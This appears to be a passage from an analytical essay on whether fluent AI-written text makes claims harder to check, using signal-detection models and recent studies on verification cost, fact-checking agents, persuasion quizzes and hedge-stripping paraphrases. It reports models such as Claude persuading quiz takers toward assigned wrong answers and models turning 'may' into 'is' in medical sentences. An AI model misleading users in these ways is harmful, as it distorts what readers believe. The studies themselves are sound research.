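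A test can also be easier than it looks. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis by their own group, still under review, in which reconstructed images differed substantially from the originals but passed a two-way identification test about 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. They passed because the test compared images on the same features that the program had used to build the reconstructions. On an independent measure, the reconstructions did little better than chance. Checking whether a paragraph has a footnote is a similarly easy test when a chatbot has learned to include footnotes in such paragraphs.

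Could more polish make up for weak evidence? Kamitani and Shirakawa show that it cannot, using a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Take the invented survey of 212 people behind the nap paragraph. Their answers went into a paper, someone wrote the paragraph from the paper, and Dana reaches a verdict from the paragraph. If each step depends only on the one before, then

$$I(\text{truth};\,\text{answers}) \;\ge\; I(\text{truth};\,\text{paragraph}) \;\ge\; I(\text{truth};\,\text{verdict}),$$

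where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the truth is whether naps improve memory. Each step can lose information about that, as the writer did by turning a survey into a trial, but no step can add any. Rewriting the paragraph happens after the survey answers are in, so it cannot make the verdict a better guide to naps than the answers were.

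The theorem covers only rewriting that uses nothing beyond the text. An editor who checks the paper and changes "trial" to "survey" adds information from outside the text. A chatbot with access to the paper might do the same. But a chatbot that only smooths the sentences adds no evidence, and neither does a second chatbot that grades them on how they read.

Easy rewriting can also weaken the evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa consider a process in which 2% of spurious results and 90% of genuine ones look convincing, so a genuine result is 45 times as likely to look convincing as a spurious one. If the author tries 20 versions and shows only the best, the chance of finding a convincing one among spurious results rises to about 33%, and the ratio falls from 45 to 2.7. A reader who sees only the chosen version cannot tell how many others there were.

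Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that their argument weakens where independent checks take little effort, for example where a program can verify a mathematical proof. The same holds in the model, where Dana's loss is s²/k. Making up for the lost surface cues would take her 30 seconds if each minute of checking gave her ten times as much information, and 50 minutes if it gave her a tenth as much. Kamitani and Shirakawa also accept that the numerator matters when it is not near 1, since a stricter test can reject genuine results along with spurious ones. Dana does this when she raises her criterion and throws out most of the valid claims.

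### When clear writing saves time

The data-processing inequality limits how much Dana can learn from a text, but not how fast she can learn it. The same editing that makes a text's surface useless for judging its validity may also make its argument easier to follow and its evidence easier to find, which corresponds to a larger k in the model.

She used to reach a d′ of 2 in 15 minutes. Without a useful surface, she needs 4 units from inspection, which takes less than 15 minutes if k rises above 0.267, an increase of a third. Above that value, fluent text saves her effort even though it has made her first impressions worthless. If she still trusts those impressions, k has to rise by about 61% to bring the time back down to 15 minutes.

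For a reader who ignores the surface, k must grow by more than a factor of

$$\frac{d'^2}{d'^2 - s^2},$$

where d′ is the accuracy she wants. For a d′ of 3 that is an increase of one eighth, which good editing might achieve. The two-minute reader would need k to rise to three and a half times its old value. Clear writing is therefore most likely to repay the people who check carefully, and quick readers will probably end up worse off.

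Fluency also speeds up only the reading, which is just part of the work. To get from 20 minutes back to 15, Dana has to save a quarter of her time. If she spends half of the 20 minutes reading the text, she must read twice as fast. If she spends only a quarter reading it and the rest on sources and data, she would get back to 15 minutes only if the reading took no time at all.

How much good prose raises k is an empirical question. We can't answer it from the experiments with hard-to-read print, because they changed only how legible the letters were.

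How quickly Dana can judge the claim also depends on how the nap paragraph is edited. If it began "In a survey of 212 people", she would see its weakness within seconds. An equally fluent version that left out how the researchers got their result would take her longer, because she would have to look for their method.

### What rereading cannot settle

In the model, d′ grows for as long as Dana keeps inspecting. That cannot be right if she only rereads, because the text is the same each time.

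In a similar test with their tones, Swets and colleagues sometimes repeated exactly the same noise, so listening again could average out only the random errors in the listener's own hearing. They estimated that these internal errors were about as large as the noise in the recording. Even unlimited repetition could then raise d′ by no more than about 41%, because half of the error variance would be the same on every hearing.

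Kamitani and Shirakawa give the general formula. If n pieces of evidence have errors that correlate with each other by ρ, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent pieces. At a correlation of 0.5, which matches the tones, no number of repetitions is worth more than two. At 0.1 the limit is ten, whether one collects a hundred pieces or a thousand. The same arithmetic applies to asking one chatbot the same question again and again, since its answers are likely to share their mistakes.

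Rereading therefore has a limit, and losing the surface cue can push Dana's target above it. Suppose the text can supply at most 3.5 units, however long she studies it. When the surface cue worked, she needed only 3, so patient reading was enough. Without the cue she needs 4, and her d′ can't exceed 1.87 unless she looks beyond the text.

Rereading the nap paragraph helps very little, because a reader can discover that the word "randomised" is false only by checking the paper cited in the footnote. A steady rate of 0.2 a minute can therefore only be an average over many claims and many kinds of checking, some of which yield nothing while others settle the matter at once.

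## What does a partial check prove, and when is checking worth its cost?

A long document may contain a hundred claims, and most readers check only some of them and judge the rest by what they find. Suppose Dana, the newsletter editor, receives an article with 20 claims, one of them false, and has time to open the sources for five. If she picks the five at random, she has a 75% chance of missing the false one.

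With one false claim among 100, five checks miss it 95% of the time. To bring that back to 75%, she has to check 25 claims, because each check, though no harder than before, is five times less likely to find the error.

The longer article is also more accurate, with 1% of its claims false compared with 5% in the shorter one. If 5% of its claims were false too, five checks would miss every false claim 77% of the time, only slightly more often than in the shorter article. Partial checks are therefore weakest on long texts that are almost entirely right, and a language model that rarely makes mistakes will produce many such texts.

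### What a passed check is worth

When Dana finds nothing wrong, she wants to know how likely it is that the article has no errors at all. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this probability the predictive value of a pass, or PVP. In their model an article is reliable, meaning that it has no invalid claims, with probability p. Otherwise f of its n claims are invalid. The reader picks b claims at random and judges each one correctly. A reliable article always passes. An unreliable one passes if she happens to pick none of the invalid claims, which has probability q:

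$$q = \prod_{j=0}^{b-1}\frac{n-f-j}{n-j}, \qquad \text{PVP} = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose half the articles Dana receives are reliable and the others each contain one invalid claim. If she checks five claims in an article and finds them all valid, the probability that the article is reliable rises from 50% to 57% if it has 20 claims, but only to 51% if it has 100. At ten minutes a source, the five checks take her 50 minutes.

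Each factor in the product is the chance that one more check misses, given that the earlier ones did. Adding a valid claim to the article adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which brings it closer to 1. Unreliable articles then pass more often, and the PVP falls towards p. The table shows this for unreliable articles with two invalid claims, again with p at a half:

| Claims in article | Unreliable articles that pass five checks | PVP after five checks | Checks needed for a PVP of 80% | Checks needed for a PVP of 90% |
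|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Dana has to check half the claims in an article, whatever its length, to keep the PVP at 80%, and about two thirds to keep it at 90%. The share of all articles that pass five checks rises from 61% for those with 10 claims to 94% for those with 80, so an editor who counted passes might think that her writers had improved.

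Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on sets of claims from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections in which each claim has a label showing whether evidence supports it. When a set of FEVEROUS claims contained two invalid ones, five checks missed both in 22.0% of sets of 10 and 88.0% of sets of 80, almost exactly as the formula predicts. But they drew the claims at random and checked them against the labels without error, so the formula was bound to hold. The tests confirm the arithmetic but don't show how people check real documents.

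The model also uses the same p for every article length, which favors long articles. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being invalid, a 20-claim article has an 82% chance of being free of errors, and a 100-claim article only 37%. Checking five claims and finding them valid then rules out errors only in those five, which raises the figures to 86% and 38%.

Passing even a good check can prove little when p, the share of candidates that are valid, is low. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes this problem in AI systems that generate candidate discoveries and keep those that pass a test. As the easy discoveries run out, new valid ones become rarer, and a once harmless false positive rate may let in more invalid results than valid ones. For example, suppose a test passes every valid candidate and 5% of invalid ones. If half the candidates are valid, 95% of those that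 pass are valid, but if only one candidate in 100 is valid, that share falls to 17%.

Dana may not need an article without a single error, and learning that a long article is mostly right takes far less work than learning that it is entirely right. The number of checks she needs to estimate roughly what share of the claims are invalid hardly depends on whether the article has 100 claims or 1,000. If she checks five claims and all are valid, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 45% of the article's claims are invalid. If she checks 25 and all are valid, that limit falls to about 10%.

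Dana would also pick the five claims that matter most or look doubtful, rather than choosing at random. Suppose clumsy wording used to make the false claim look doubtful enough that she included it in her five 60% of the time. If a chatbot then polishes every sentence, she loses that hint and her chance of finding the false claim drops to 25%. Polish can therefore weaken a partial check even if she judges each claim she checks as well as ever. On the other hand, errors often have a common cause. If the writer misread one paper and drew five claims from it, checking any one of them against the paper may expose all five.

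Readers also overlook claims. In *FactReview* (2026), which describes an AI system of the same name for checking research papers, ten graduate students with reviewing experience listed the claims in 36 papers. On average, they found 68.3% of the claims in a pooled list that the researchers compiled from the students' lists and the system's. If errors are equally likely in listed and overlooked claims, a student who checked every claim on her own list would still miss a given error about a third of the time.

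### Ignoring, trusting and verifying

A check that settles the matter may still cost more than it is worth. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a reader who can ignore a paper, trust it unchecked, or verify it and use it only if it is correct. The author's reputation, ρ, is the probability that the paper is correct. Using a correct result is worth V, using an incorrect one does damage D, and verification costs $c_v$. The average payoffs are

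$$\text{ignore: } 0, \qquad \text{trust: } \rho V-(1-\rho)D, \qquad \text{verify: } \rho V-c_v.$$

Verifying beats ignoring if $c_v$ is less than ρV, the average value of the correct results that the reader would otherwise pass over. It beats trusting if $c_v$ is less than (1−ρ)D, the average damage that she would otherwise suffer. So ρ has to lie between $c_v/V$ and $1-c_v/D$. There is room between those limits only if

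$$\frac{c_v}{V} < 1-\frac{c_v}{D}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad c_v < \frac{VD}{V+D}.$$

If verification takes any more effort than this, it is never the best choice, whoever wrote the paper. The reader then trusts papers with ρ of at least D/(V+D) and ignores the others.

Kuhle draws his figures with V = 1 and D = 2, which puts the cutoff at 0.67. Two papers show what happens on either side of it:

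| Reputation | Ignore | Trust | Verify at a cost of 0.3 | Verify at a cost of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

If checking a paper has a cost of 0.3, the reader does best to verify both papers. At 0.8, she does best to verify neither. She ignores the first, even though it is more likely right than wrong, and trusts the second, knowing that a quarter of such papers are wrong.

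The cutoff is always below V, however large D is. Even when a mistake would be disastrous, a check is never worth more than the result itself, because the reader can choose not to use the paper. A doctor who has to treat a patient today may not have that option, in which case the model understates the value of checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that scarce expertise and long waits before errors show raise the cost of verification, and that some checks can become uneconomic while remaining technically possible. In Kuhle's model, a check becomes uneconomic when its cost exceeds VD/(V+D).

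Kuhle assumes perfect verification but also gives the payoff for a check that catches an error only with probability η. Using that payoff in the derivation lowers the cutoff to ηVD/(V+D), which can be applied to Dana's five checks. If one of 20 claims is wrong, η is 0.25 and the five checks together are worth at most 0.17. If one of 100 claims is wrong, η is 0.05 and they are worth at most 0.03.

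After a pass, the probability that the article is reliable must also be high enough to justify using it. Bańka and Chudziak derive the same threshold for this probability as Kuhle, D/(V+D), which is two thirds here. If half of all articles are reliable and the rest have two invalid claims each, an article that passes five checks reaches the threshold only if it has 17 claims or fewer.

In Kuhle's model, when writing becomes easier, readers verify a smaller share of papers even if each check takes as long as before, because authors write more and more papers compete for each hour of readers' attention. In one of his examples, readers initially verify authors with reputations between 0.35 and 0.82, and check about half of all papers. If the effort of writing falls to a tenth, the range narrows under his equations to between 0.64 and 0.68, and readers check about 6% of papers. They ignore authors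 below the range and trust those above it. The range widens again only if AI reduces the attention needed for a check by a larger proportion than it reduces the effort of writing.

Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues as evidence that reputation matters. In it, 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it named only its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 48% when it named nobody and 65% when it named only a junior co-author. This shows that reputation sways referees who read a paper, but the experiment did not test whether they check less as the number of papers grows.

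Reputation is the only cue in the model, but good prose used to be another. Suppose an unknown author with ρ at 0.5 writes well, at a time when valid papers are three times as likely as invalid ones to be well written. Her prose raises the probability that her paper is valid to 0.75, and a reader who can't spare the effort to verify it will trust it. Once invalid papers are just as likely to be well written, the probability stays at 0.5 and the reader ignores the paper. A competent newcomer can therefore lose her readers because of fluent machine-written text, even if that text deceives no one.

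### What it costs an AI agent to check an article

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a measure of the gap between writing and checking. The researchers asked seven language models for 5,880 misleading articles of 200 to 400 words on subjects such as vaccines and interest rates. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, then fact-checked the articles, with instructions to extract 10 to 20 claims from each and look for evidence on every claim.

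| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Average of all articles | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratio of 169 is mostly due to Grok-4.1-Fast's low price. Writing costs differ by a factor of 33 between the cheapest and most expensive models, but checking costs differ by a factor of only 1.4. Huang and colleagues left out refusals and unusable answers, so the figures understate the cost of getting a misleading article from a model that often refuses.

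These costs don't include any human work, and the agent's checks were fairly light. Search fees made up about two thirds of the total. At 2.5 cents a search, that is four to five searches per article, or fewer than one for every two claims. The 18 cents covers an attempt to check the claims, but the agent could not settle those that needed an expert or unpublished data.

Deeper checks cost far more, even when AI does them. *FactReview* spent an average of $3.20 per research paper on model calls, and $14.40 in total when it also completed an experiment.

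People are slower. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 lay readers check an article based on statistics, with AI tools and the underlying data beside the text. The readers took 24.3 minutes on average to reach six verdicts. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that is about $8, or 45 times what Huang and colleagues' agent cost per article. The multiple is at most a rough guide, because the two tasks differ so much.

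One of the generated articles shows why the easiest checks may not help. It reported that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had left interest rates unchanged in March 2024. The agent found that all nine of the people, institutions and contact details it looked up were real, but only one of the five claims listed was fully supported. For example, the article gave 151,000 new jobs where the official figure was 275,000. Looking up the names would have made the article seem more trustworthy. A close reading would have exposed a contradiction, because the article called the vote unanimous and later reported a dissent.

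### Fluency, length or the number of claims?

The effort of checking a text could depend on how well it reads, how long it is or how many claims it makes. Ma divides verification into tasks, which helps to separate these factors. In addition to the four described earlier (finding the claims, locating their evidence, recovering unstated assumptions and testing whether the evidence supports the claims), he lists judging whether the methods suit the question and keeping track of limitations and contradictions. He argues that validity often takes the most work to judge, because a paper spreads one argument over many pages. A claim may appear in slightly different forms in the abstract, results and conclusion, while the limitation that undermines it appears only once, somewhere else.

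Finding the claims and keeping track of the limitations takes longer in a longer text, even if it contains no more claims. The time needed to locate evidence and test whether it supports the claims grows with the number of claims. Judging the methods depends mostly on the reader's expertise. Clear prose should make claims faster to find, but smooth prose can also hide a missing step in the argument. This division of the work is plausible, but Ma does not estimate how much time or money any part of it takes.

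We cannot separate the three using the VEX-Bench costs either, because the articles were all short and fluent, with a similar number of claims. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score how well each article passed for real journalism. Articles from the two highest-scoring prompting methods cost about 17 cents to check, and so did articles from the lowest-scoring method. Polish therefore did not visibly raise the agent's costs. But there were only seven methods, the usable articles from each came from a different mix of models, and an agent working through fixed instructions may not respond to polish as a person would.

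The same model scored how hard each article would be to check. Articles from the method with the highest difficulty scores cost slightly less than average to check. This may be because an agent that finds no evidence stops searching, whereas a human fact-checker might start calling experts.

Some simulations assume that writing style affects how hard a claim is to check. In *PA-User* (2026), a simulated reader has limited effort to spend, and the effort each check takes depends on features such as how much sentence length varies and how often the writer hedges. The researchers chose these features because they help to distinguish human from machine writing. The simulation cannot show whether they also make a false claim harder to refute, because it assumes that they do.

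Huang and colleagues' agent also checked the genuine news stories that the models had rewritten, but the cost figures cover only the generated articles. Figures for the genuine stories would show whether misleading articles take more checking than genuine ones on the same topics. They would not isolate the effect of fluency, because professional journalists also write fluently.

To separate the effects of fluency, length and claim density on checking time, researchers would need to write up one set of valid and invalid claims twice at the same length, once smoothly and once awkwardly. A third version could add words but no claims, and a fourth could fit more claims into the original length. Different readers would get each version, and the researchers would compare how long each group needed to reach the same d′, a measure of how well readers tell valid claims from invalid ones. Comparing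 only the time readers chose to spend could mislead, because readers of the smooth version might finish sooner and miss more errors.

Such an experiment might show that fluency and the number of claims multiply each other's effect. In the single-claim model, losing the surface cue added five minutes to Dana's work. If she wanted the same accuracy on every claim, she would need an extra 100 minutes for an article with 20 claims and more than eight extra hours for one with 100.

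## Do ordinary readers accept false claims more often when a machine writes them?

Researchers who compare machine-written text with human text rarely time how long people spend checking it. Most ask readers to say who wrote a passage, rate its credibility or judge whether it is true. Only the last task can show whether people accept more false claims from machines, and researchers also have to include true claims to tell poorer judgement from greater trust. In the two large experiments that allow this comparison, people accepted somewhat more false claims from machines than from human writers. They also accepted more true claims from machines, and they told true claims from false ones about as well as they did with human writers.

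### Guessing the author

People are mostly poor at guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell machine-made text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of the studies, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers found no convincing evidence that people could beat chance. In six others, with 916 participants in total, the researchers concluded that people could. For text, only 2 of 24 results were reliably above 50%.

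That last count probably understates how well people can spot machine-written text. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges, not the number of texts they read, and some studies had very few judges. For example, two raters of applications to a physical therapy course spotted the machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but by that method a sample of two is too small for the result to count as reliably above chance. A warning may also improve people's judgments. In a small study of chat conversations, people who knew that their partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know.

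None of this shows that anyone believed a false claim, and neither does the study of scientific abstracts that Kamitani and Shirakawa mention. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors* (Gao and colleagues, 2023), four reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's abstracts for real ones and 14% of the real ones for ChatGPT's. They therefore judged authorship well above chance, with a d′ of about 1.5. The reviewers saw no abstracts that a person had made up, so the experiment can't show whether a machine's inventions are more convincing than a person's.

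### Rating how credible a text seems

Credibility ratings come closer to measuring belief. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on the important parts of a text 100 times, as in the game of telephone. The model worked only from the previous version each time, then wrote a final version for human readers. In each of several experiments, about 200 people read either the original or the final version.

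In one experiment, readers rated the credibility of texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. A heavily hedged text scored 3.8 out of 7 before the relay and 4.4 after it, while a very assertive text rose from 3.4 to 4.3. Readers also trusted the relayed versions more, but they were no more eager to use sweeteners.

However, the ten original texts that Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote for their relays were odd in tone, ranging from "merely hypothetical" to "biological certainty", and the model moved them all towards the same moderately confident tone. Readers may have just preferred a normal tone to a strange one, in which case a competent human editor could have achieved the same gain.

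Other texts seemed worse after the relay. A balanced discussion of data privacy seemed less fair to the different points of view (4.9 out of 7, down from 5.9), and personal posts about changing jobs seemed less genuine.

The relay also removed information. A 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words, and readers of the short version answered 42% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original. This does not necessarily mean they believed anything false. Only 1% could name the councilman who opposed the plan, presumably because the relay had usually dropped his name. Readers noticed that something was missing and rated the short version as less informative. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured credibility and recall on different texts, so their results do not show that people found a text more credible while learning less from it.

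Hedges were among the first things to disappear. Dropping one can make a claim invalid, because evidence that supports "may" often does not support "is". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, looked for such changes when five models rewrote scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. In one example, a radiologist had listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence to say that the disease was the explanation.

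The models changed how certain the text sounded in 13% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Most of them raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One Claude model raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Human writers do this too, and Belem and colleagues cite estimates that the media inflate about 30% of the scientific findings they report.

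Another language model made these comparisons, and Belem and colleagues tested it by asking 129 people which text in a pair sounded more certain. The people agreed with each other only weakly, and the model matched their average judgement better than a typical participant did. The study is therefore fair evidence that rewriting changes how certain a text sounds. It does not show how that change affects belief, because participants were not asked whether the texts were right.

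In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three abstracts of the same paper: the authors' original, a version edited by a small Meta model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Readers rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones lowest.

Comparing the original and edited abstracts comes fairly close to isolating the effect of wording, since the model worked from the authors' own text. But its instructions also set a length of 150 to 200 words and listed what an abstract should contain. All the papers had passed peer review, so the experiment gives no reason to think the extra trust was misplaced.

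Readers' beliefs about the author also affected their ratings in this study. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes a similar effect for labels on headlines, even when the headlines are true.

An older experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), measured belief more directly. Among people who had read no article, 24.4% agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read a version by GPT-3. GPT-3's version was also persuasive, but slightly less so than the original. The experiment included no true articles, so these figures do not give a d′.

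### A quiz with a persuader

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested belief in both true and false answers. Of their 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and the rest could chat with a persuader, who was either one of the other 354 participants or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024.

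For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and quiz takers earned money for right answers. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help.

In a second study, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and compared it with the human persuaders from the first study on the types of question that both studies included. The table gives the share of advice that quiz takers followed, with d′ and c calculated from those averages:

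| Persuader | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all questions) | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Claude (all questions) | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
| People (shared question types) | 89.8% | 28.2% | 1.84 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek (shared question types) | 91.9% | 34.7% | 1.79 | −0.50 |

Quiz takers followed Claude's wrong advice about 10 percentage points more often than wrong advice from human persuaders, but its right advice only 3.5 points more often. This difference may not reflect worse judgement, because people already followed 85% of the right advice from humans, which left little room for an increase. The measure d′, which allows for this limit, tracks how well people tell right advice from wrong. It fell by only about 0.1, too small a change to interpret when calculated from group averages. The criterion, which measures people's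 overall tendency to follow advice, shifted about twice as far, towards following it. DeepSeek's results show much the same pattern, although Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

So quiz takers with Claude resembled Ben, who believes more of everything, rather than Carla, who is worse at telling valid claims from invalid ones. As with Dana, this doesn't necessarily mean their standards had dropped, because Claude may have made a better case for whichever answer it had to defend.

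The quiz scores show the same pattern. People working alone got 70.2% right. With Claude, people got 82.4% right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, an average of about 69%. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%, an average of 70%. These scores should match the table because there were two possible answers, but they differ slightly. Both Claude and the human persuaders moved people towards the answer they defended, while average accuracy stayed close to that of people working alone.

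Whether Claude's extra persuasiveness does harm depends on how often its advice is right. In the quiz, half of the advice was wrong. At the rates in the table, people would make fewer mistakes with Claude than with a human persuader if more than about three quarters of the advice were right, though they would still get more false beliefs from the advice that was wrong.

### Why Claude persuaded more people

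Liu and colleagues' experiment did not isolate fluency. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Standard formulas based on word and sentence length put Claude's messages at an American eighth-grade reading level and the human ones between third and fourth grade. Claude's text was harder to read by that measure, so its advantage is unlikely to come from the ease of reading that psychologists studied by varying colours and typefaces. Longer words and fuller explanations may have made Claude seem more expert.

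Claude also hedged less and used more emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". When Liu and colleagues analysed five features of the messages together, including length and emotional tone, only the frequency of emphatic words explained a reliable part of Claude's advantage. But they did not vary the features experimentally, and messages with more emphatic words may also differ in other ways, such as having better arguments. DeepSeek used emphatic words more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

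Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It started about 13 percentage points ahead of human persuaders and lost about one point per question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The human persuaders did not become more or less persuasive as the quiz went on.

Nearly all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People followed about 53% of its wrong advice on the first question and 39% on the last, according to a straight-line estimate from the published figures. They followed its correct advice almost as often at the end as at the beginning. If they had only grown more suspicious, they should have started to reject correct advice as well, so they had probably become a little better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

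Part of the reason may have been that quiz takers sometimes caught Claude out, remaining at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. After this happened, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who know more are more likely to catch a persuader out and less likely to need its advice, which could explain some of this difference. But the same should then be true with human persuaders, for whom the figures were almost equal (59.1% and 60.0%).

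People could easily notice bad advice in the quiz because half of the advice was wrong and they could answer most of the questions without help. They would have far fewer chances to notice the errors of a chatbot that gives one wrong answer in fifty, on subjects they know little about.

### Headlines, tweets and medical advice

The largest of these experiments, *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026), found almost no difference between human and machine text. About 27,000 people in 27 European countries read eight short headlines about the war between Russia and Ukraine and rated how real each one seemed on a four-point scale. Four headlines were real and four were fake, with two of each written by people and two by AI.

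Participants were not good at telling real headlines from fake ones, whether a human or an AI wrote them. They rated 57% of the real headlines and 34% of the fake ones as mostly or completely real, a d′ of about 0.6. AI headlines seemed very slightly more real than human ones (2.40 against 2.34), whether they were true or fake. The gap between real and fake was 0.50 standard deviations for human headlines and 0.51 for AI ones. So people distinguished real from fake equally well for both kinds of headline, and at most their criterion for calling a headline real shifted a little.

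Stefkovics and Gere expected people to find the AI headlines less believable. They cite an American study of false news about COVID-19 in which people rated machine-written items as less accurate than human-written ones. In their own data, the source made little difference in any country, or among people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking.

The averages are precise because the study had many participants, but it used only two headlines for each combination of source and truth, and different headlines might have produced a different result. Some of the AI items also included generated images. Headlines are also so short that readers have little chance to spot a false one by its clumsy writing.

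Spitale and colleagues tested another short form of text, comparing tweets from Twitter users with tweets by GPT-3. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that respondents recognised 92% of the false human tweets as false and 89% of the false GPT-3 ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it covers only false tweets.

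If respondents did better on GPT-3's true tweets, their d′ did not necessarily fall. An improvement from 78% to 83% on true tweets would cancel the loss on false ones. The title of Spitale and colleagues' paper, *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, suggests that accuracy on true tweets did improve. Many people who cite the experiment mention only the false tweets, which gives the impression that machine text made readers worse at judging.

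In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to assess 15 short chatbot conversations about medical problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. On average, 75% judged the accurate advice to be accurate, and 23% judged the inaccurate advice to be accurate. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4, with almost no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice. The share who accepted inaccurate advice ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with disturbed vision.

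The chatbot's wording made little difference, because participants thought it sounded confident even when its advice was worded tentatively. This is weak evidence against the idea that people believe machines because of their emphatic tone. Tone, accuracy and disclaimers did not vary independently, everyone saw the conversations in the same order, and the researchers decided which advice was accurate without asking a doctor. They also did not include advice from a person, so they could not test whether people accept more bad advice when a machine writes it.

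*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT study in which patients often trusted medical recommendations from AI more than those from human doctors, even when the AI was wrong. This is more worrying than the other findings because people might act on the advice. To know whether the patients had become worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, we would also need to know how much they trusted the AI when it was right. If they trusted correct AI advice more as well, they would be like the quiz takers who followed Claude.

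### What changed besides the wording

None of these experiments varied fluency by itself:

| Study | What people judged | Both true and false claims? | What else changed with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | credibility | no | length, tone, content |
| Akpinar and colleagues | quality and trustworthiness | no | length, structure |
| Liu and colleagues | which answer was right | yes | length, vocabulary, confidence, arguments |
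| Stefkovics and Gere | whether headlines were real | yes | the headlines' content, some images |
| Spitale and colleagues | whether tweets were accurate | yes | the tweets' content |
| Denecke and Gabarron | whether advice was accurate | yes, but all from a machine | the advice itself, disclaimers |

The nearly constant d′ in Liu and colleagues' quiz does not refute the worry that polished text makes valid and invalid claims harder to tell apart. The worry is that readers lose a useful cue, and readers in the quiz had little of that cue to lose. The same paid persuaders wrote both the right and the wrong advice, and chance decided which they had to defend, so a well-written message from a person was no sign of a right answer either. In the model with Dana, the newsletter editor, this means that s was close to zero before Claude came in. If Claude then made right and wrong answers more convincing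 to a similar degree, the model predicts that the criterion moves and d′ stays the same.

The human text would have to come from a setting where careless people write carelessly. The tweets used by Spitale and colleagues came closest, because Twitter users had written the human ones for their own purposes. People believed the machine's false tweets about 3 percentage points more often than the human ones, on topics that most respondents already knew. The gap could be larger on unfamiliar subjects, where readers depend more on how a text reads.

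Liu and colleagues also told quiz takers that they would be excluded if they searched the web. This kept outside information from affecting the comparison, but people could check the advice only against what they already knew. The results therefore cannot show whether people who are free to look up an answer are less likely to do so after reading a long, confident explanation than after reading 14 words from a stranger.

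## Do paid raters and experts miss errors in well-written answers?

AI developers pay people to compare chatbot answers, both to measure how good a model is and to train it. These raters have more reason to look for errors than someone reading the news, and some may search the web, which the quiz takers who chatted with Claude could not do. In a 2023 experiment, paid raters still missed most of the factual errors in ordinary answers and nearly all in assertive ones. In other experiments, highly educated raters and programmers caught many errors, but it is unclear how much this was due to knowledge rather than time and care.

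### Learning to sound like ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups tried to match ChatGPT by training smaller, freely available models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did the same in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. They asked 71 crowd workers, who are paid for short online tasks, to compare the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which model had written which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

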